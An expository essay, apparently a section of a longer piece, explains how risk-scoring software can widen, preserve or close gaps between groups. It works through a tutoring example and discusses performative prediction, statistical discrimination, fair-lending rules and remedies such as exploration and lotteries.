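Suppose a university has two equally large groups of students, A and B, with the same ability. With a tutor, 60 percent of students pass their first year, compared with 40 percent without one. The university has tutors for half of its students. Initially, 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B get a tutor, perhaps because group A's schools have always had better contacts at the university. So 52 percent of A and 48 percent of B pass, a gap of 4 percentage points.

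New students arrive each year, and the university now shares out its tutors according to last year's results. Group A's share is 50 percent plus *k* times last year's gap, and group B's is 50 percent minus the same amount. The number *k* measures how strongly the university reacts. The two shares differ by 2*k* times the gap, and a tutor adds 0.2 to a student's chance of passing, so

*next gap* = 2 × 0.2 × *k* × *last gap*.

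The table shows the gap in points. A negative number means that group B is ahead.

| How the university reacts | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favours the group that did better (*k* = 5) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Favours it less strongly (*k* = 2.5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Favours it slightly (*k* = 1) | 4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Slightly favours the group that did worse (*k* = −1) | 4 | −1.6 | 0.64 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
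| Strongly favours the group that did worse (*k* = −5) | 4 | −8 | 16 | −20 | 20 |

Favouring the stronger group makes the gap grow only if *k* is above 2.5. At *k* = 1, group A still gets more tutors in year 2, but the gap shrinks each year to 40 percent of its previous size. Aiming help at the weaker group also closes the gap, but a university that overreacts alternates between favouring one group and the other. Austria's planned rule for jobseekers resembles the top rows, and the Flemish rule resembles the bottom ones.

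The size of the help's effect matters as much as *k* does. If a tutor added only 5 points, which is roughly the best estimate of a red label's effect in Wisconsin, *k* would have to be above 10 for the gap to grow, and the gap could never exceed 5 points. Critics therefore can't argue both that a system's help is worthless and that withholding it creates a large gap.

With *k* = 5 the gap stops at 20 points because every student in group A has a tutor and nobody in group B does. Software that predicts a 60 percent pass rate for A and 40 percent for B is then exactly right every year, so an accuracy check finds no errors. Half of all students still pass, so the university's overall results look normal too. The university can't tell from its records what a tutor would do for a student in group B, because none of them has one.

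Checking the predictions while the gap is still growing would mislead the university in another way. Software trained on the first year's results predicts that 48 percent of group B will pass in the second year, but only 46 percent do. An analyst might conclude that the software had overestimated group B, and lower the group's scores.

The example assumes that nothing carries over from one year to the next, but people's skills, savings and credit records do. Suppose half of each gap would last into the next year whatever the university did. The multiplier becomes 0.5 + 0.4*k*, so at *k* = 1 the gap shrinks by only a tenth a year and takes nearly seven years to halve. It grows if *k* is above 1.25. In North Carolina, the effects of optimistic teachers on test scores faded within a year, which is close to the case where nothing carries over. Credit records probably carry over much more.

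The first gap could also come from luck. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, modelled two identical groups that compete for college places over many generations. In the model, colleges treat the groups alike and admit successful people first, and people who attend are more likely to be successful in the next round. Chance opens gaps, especially in small populations, but on average they close again.

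Gaps close more slowly when college matters more. In an invented example, college has room for 30 percent of people, and 90 percent of those who attend become successful. If 30 percent of those who don't attend also become successful, a 20-point gap between the groups shrinks to 7.5 points in a generation. If only 10 percent of them do, it shrinks to 14 points. Pokharel and colleagues then gave whichever group was ahead a slight extra advantage, such as better contacts, and found that gaps that had begun by luck became permanent.

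### Predictions that stay right on their own data

The mathematics of performative prediction describes what happened when the gap reached 20 points. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, starts from the fact that using a model changes the population. Write *E*(θ, φ) for the average error of a model φ on the people as they are when an organisation uses a model θ. The model θ is *performatively stable* if

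*E*(θ, θ) ≤ *E*(θ, φ) for every model φ.

This means that nobody could find a better model using the data that θ produces. It is *performatively optimal* if

*E*(θ, θ) ≤ *E*(φ, φ) for every model φ,

which means that no other model would have a lower error on the data that the other model would itself produce. An organisation can test for stability with its own records. As *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out, optimality is a claim about what would have happened under different decisions, and the records don't contain that.

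With *k* = 5, the university has at least two stable models, meaning models whose predictions come true when it acts on them. One predicts 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B, which sends all the tutors to A. The other predicts 50 percent for both, which splits the tutors equally. This second model is easily disturbed, because one unlucky year for group B would be enough to start the gap growing again.

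An optimal model is not necessarily good for people either. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. This is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the unequal model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the equal model. The unequal model has the lower error because results are easier to predict when one group gets all the help. If the university compared the number of passes instead, the two models would tie, and it would prefer the equal one only if it valued equality itself.

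Retraining often leads to a stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for a broad class of methods that keep learning from new data and eventually do almost as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. So if a company reports that its model has settled down after several updates, that isn't evidence that the model is harmless.

### Employers whose beliefs come true

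In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published a model in which two groups start out identical, yet one does worse. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) summarises it. Employers believe that workers from one group are less likely to have trained, so they give fewer of them good jobs. Those workers then expect less from training, and fewer of them train, which makes the employers' belief correct.

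An example with invented numbers shows how a gap between groups can persist without anyone making a mistake. A good job is worth $10,000 more than a bad one. In both groups, workers' training costs are spread evenly from nothing to $10,000. Employers can't see who has trained, so they use a test. Trained workers pass 40 percent of the time, untrained workers fail 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. Employers hire everyone who passes, but they hire people with unclear results only if at least 75 percent of them are trained.

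| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on an unclear result | Hire | Reject |
| Chance of a good job with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a good job without training | 20% | 0% |
| What training is worth | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Share who train | 80% | 40% |
| Trained workers among those with unclear results | 92% | 67% |

Employers are right to trust an unclear result from group A and to distrust one from group B. If they had treated the groups the other way round from the start, the groups' outcomes would be swapped. Coate and Loury's model therefore has several possible outcomes for the same people, and which one they get depends on history. In the model, one period of trusting group B's unclear results might be enough to break the cycle by changing how many of its members train.

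Forcing employers to hire both groups at equal rates may or may not close the gap. According to *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), Coate and Loury showed that affirmative action can leave one group still training too little. In the example, employers hire 84 percent of group A, so equal hiring means they must also hire 84 percent of group B. If 80 percent of group B train, employers can meet that target by holding both groups to the same standard, and the gap closes. But if employers expect little of group B and fill the quota by also hiring three quarters of the people who fail, training becomes worth only $2,000 and 20 percent of the group train, half as many as before.

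Yang tested this reaction in an experiment with 553 people and found that the disadvantaged group invested 17.7 percent more. This counts against the assumption that people who expect unfair treatment give up, but it is compatible with some versions of the model, because the effect of a stricter standard depends on the test. Suppose that trained workers pass 80 percent of the time, and untrained workers get an unclear result 60 percent of the time. If an employer accepts unclear results, training is worth $4,000, since many untrained people get the job anyway. If the employer rejects them, training is worth $8,000, so the group that employers distrust trains more.

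The French supermarket workers put in less effort under biased managers, whereas Yang's participants trained harder. Both reactions are probably real, but which is more common among people scored by software is unknown. Training harder also doesn't guarantee a fair result, because an employer who never looks at applications below the cut-off won't notice the extra effort.

### Fairness rules that lower scores

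Helping the weaker group works in the university example because a tutor never makes anyone worse off, but a loan can leave a borrower worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that a rule requiring a bank to lend equally to two groups can harm the group it is meant to protect.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" uses the credit scores of 301,536 Americans from 2003 and assumes that repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses $4 on each default for every $1 it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80 percent. If the bank maximizes profit, it lends to people whom the loan will probably help, but it refuses those with a chance of repayment between two thirds and 80 percent,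 who would also benefit on average.

In an invented group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 30 have a 75 percent chance and 50 have a 40 percent chance.

| Loans to the group | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the profitable ones) | +10.5 points |
| 50 | +16.1 points |
| 80 | −1.9 points |

Some lending beyond what the bank would choose is better for the group, but too much is worse than no lending at all. In one simulation, the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. When it had to approve equal shares of Black and white applicants, it lent so much to Black applicants that their average score fell. When the bank instead lost ten times as much on a default, it broke even only on applicants with a 91 percent chance of repaying. This made it so cautious that the same rule did no harm. A rule requiring the bank to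 approve equal shares of the people in each group who would repay did not lower the average score in either case.

The result is a warning about one kind of fairness rule, not a general argument against fairness rules. It covers a single round and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Liu, Dean and colleagues also found that fairness rules cause harm in fewer situations when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, which is the mistake that critics of scoring suspect. A lender that knew how loans change people's scores could choose the number of loans that helps the group most, instead of using equal approval rates to approximate that number.

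More recent work finds cases where a fairer rule is better for both the lender and applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulated 500,000 applicants with credit data from the same source. This time a refusal also lowered a person's score, by 50 points. Their rule put some weight on reducing rejections in the worse-off group, without making the lender reject anyone else. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, the rule lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 580 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged. This reduced the lender's later losses, because people who repaid came back as better customers. But a rule that tried to equalise the groups also raised the cut-off for white applicants, and the lender then did best with no fairness rule.

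Valdrighi and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which scores could only fall. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy, yet the lender's accuracy improved. Rejecting someone who would have repaid counts as an error, and after the new borrowers defaulted and their scores dropped, more of these rejections became correct. The harm therefore raised accuracy, whereas in the university example accuracy only failed to reveal it.

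### How little anyone has measured

In the models, gaps between groups can grow, persist or close. There is little evidence on which of these happens in real systems, and most of it covers only one round.

In schools, only the effect of teachers' expectations on finishing college seems to last, and that finding doesn't concern software. At work, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that more than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the screening software's results were unequal enough to draw federal scrutiny for discrimination. This is much more worrying than the name audits because the study covers real applications from people with different schooling and experience. But we can't tell from a gap in one round of applications whether the rejections made the next round worse.

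The strongest evidence that a score makes itself true is Duarte and Fonseca's study of credit scores, which found that a lower score caused extra defaults. The study followed borrowers for two years, so it doesn't show whether those defaults lowered scores further and led to more defaults over a decade. If this cycle is strong for Black Americans, the racial gap in average scores should widen with age. The gap narrows slightly between ages 30 and 60, though other things that change with age could hide the cycle's effect.

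No study seems to have followed the same people from a risk score at university to a hiring system and then to a lender. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because a gap can accumulate across institutions without growing at any of them. Suppose that 52 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B get through each of three stages, such as a degree, a job offer and a mortgage. If the stages are independent, about 14.1 percent of group A and 11.1 percent of group B get through all three, which makes a person in group B about a fifth less likely to succeed. Each institution would see only its own 4-point gap. In reality the stages affect one another, as when Denise's failed calculus course lowers her chance of an engineering job.

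Pokharel and colleagues cite research on education and careers in which small early advantages grow over time, a pattern that Merton called the Matthew effect. This research makes it plausible that advantages accumulate, but it doesn't show how much software adds to the process, because families, neighbourhoods and employers produced lasting gaps long before automated scoring existed.

### Changing what happens after the score

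In the university example, the same software could lead to a 20-point gap or to almost none, because *k* depends on the university, not the software. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that a model's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. A bias audit can find equal error rates in a hiring tool that doesn't predict job performance at all. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores to help them set bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. According to research Narayanan quotes, this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did. Checking the scores for racial bias would not have revealed this difference.

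The argument is slightly overstated for cases where the score nearly determines the decision. When a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, errors in the score determine who gets a loan, and Blattner and Nelson estimated that noisier scores could explain up to half of the gap in mortgage approvals. Statistical checks are still worth running in these cases, but they can't replace comparing what happens to people with and without the system.

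An alternative to ranking people by risk is to rank them by how much they would benefit from help. Narayanan gives the example of two students who may drop out, one because of academic struggles and the other to start a company. Their risk may be the same, but only the first has much use for tutoring. In the Swiss simulations, choosing each jobseeker's programme by its estimated benefit also narrowed the gap between women and men. But this approach won't always narrow a gap. If a tutor added 25 points for group A and 15 for group B, perhaps because A's schools had prepared them better, a university that considered only benefit would give every tutor to group A. Staff also have to use the estimates, and the employment caseworkers who had such a tool mostly ignored it.

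Employers and lenders never learn about the people they turn away. *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, by Baek and Makhdoumi, models a firm that judges applicants more accurately if it has recently hired from their group. Because data go out of date, a firm that stops hiring from a group gradually loses the ability to recognise good applicants from it. The remedy is exploration, which means choosing some people in order to learn about them.

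Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built two programs to choose whom to interview and tested them on applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The standard program picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring program picks those whose chance could plausibly be highest. If one applicant's chance is 30 percent, give or take 2 points, and another's is 27 percent, give or take 10, the standard program picks the first and the exploring program picks the second. The company has less data on groups it has rarely interviewed, so its estimates for them are less certain, and the exploring program picks more of them without any instruction to favour them.

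| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees later hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard program | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring program | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard program cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the exploring program more than doubled it. The applicants the exploring program chose were hired far more often than those the recruiters chose, though 5 percentage points less often than those the standard program chose. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the programs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees were still higher than when recruiters chose.

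These results were calculated from old applications, not observed at a company using the program. Li and colleagues could see outcomes only for people the company had interviewed, so they estimated the rest from similar applicants. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had noticed something good about the people they picked that wasn't in the files. To check, the researchers compared applicants whom the company had randomly assigned to strict or lenient screeners. Those who got past the strict screeners did no better, which suggests that recruiters had no such extra knowledge. A remaining weakness is that the company's own interviewers influenced who was hired, though job ratings and promotions, available for only a few people, gave similar results.

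Exploration is also easier to defend for interviews than for loans. An applicant who is interviewed and rejected loses an afternoon, but a borrower who defaults on an experimental loan may lose 150 points from their credit score and the chance of another loan. A lender could limit the harm by starting with small loans.

A simpler method is to choose some people at random. HR Dive quotes Bana, a researcher, as advising employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. Bana also advises repeating this regularly, because jobs change faster than the software does. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a company that did something similar for software engineers by letting a program randomly overrule experienced screeners. Either method gives an employer results for people it would normally have rejected.

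The university could also give some tutoring places by lot. Suppose it has 1,000 students in each group and the gap has reached its maximum. If it gives 100 of its 1,000 places by lot, about 50 go to group B. Around 30 of those students pass, compared with the 20 implied by the software's 40 percent prediction. A difference that large would rarely be chance, so one year would be enough to show that the prediction reflected the lack of tutors. If a tutor raised the pass rate by only 5 percentage points, the university would need nearly 800 tutored students from group B to be fairly sure of detecting the effect, so it would have to pool data from several years or universities.

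A lottery denies help to some people who need it, but the university has too few tutors to help everyone anyway. In this example a place does as much good for one student as for another, so drawing lots does not reduce the number who pass. A lottery is harder to justify where the software can accurately predict who will benefit. In that case, an organisation could limit the lottery to people near the cut-off, whose claims are about equal, though it would then learn nothing about the people far below it.

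A lottery is useless if nobody records what happens next. Wisconsin, for example, had no systematic record of the help that followed its labels. An organisation needs to record each person's score, the decision, the help they actually got and the eventual result, including for the people it turned away. Universities can find some of these results in graduation records, and lenders can find some in credit files. Employers have the hardest time, because the results for rejected applicants are in other companies' records.
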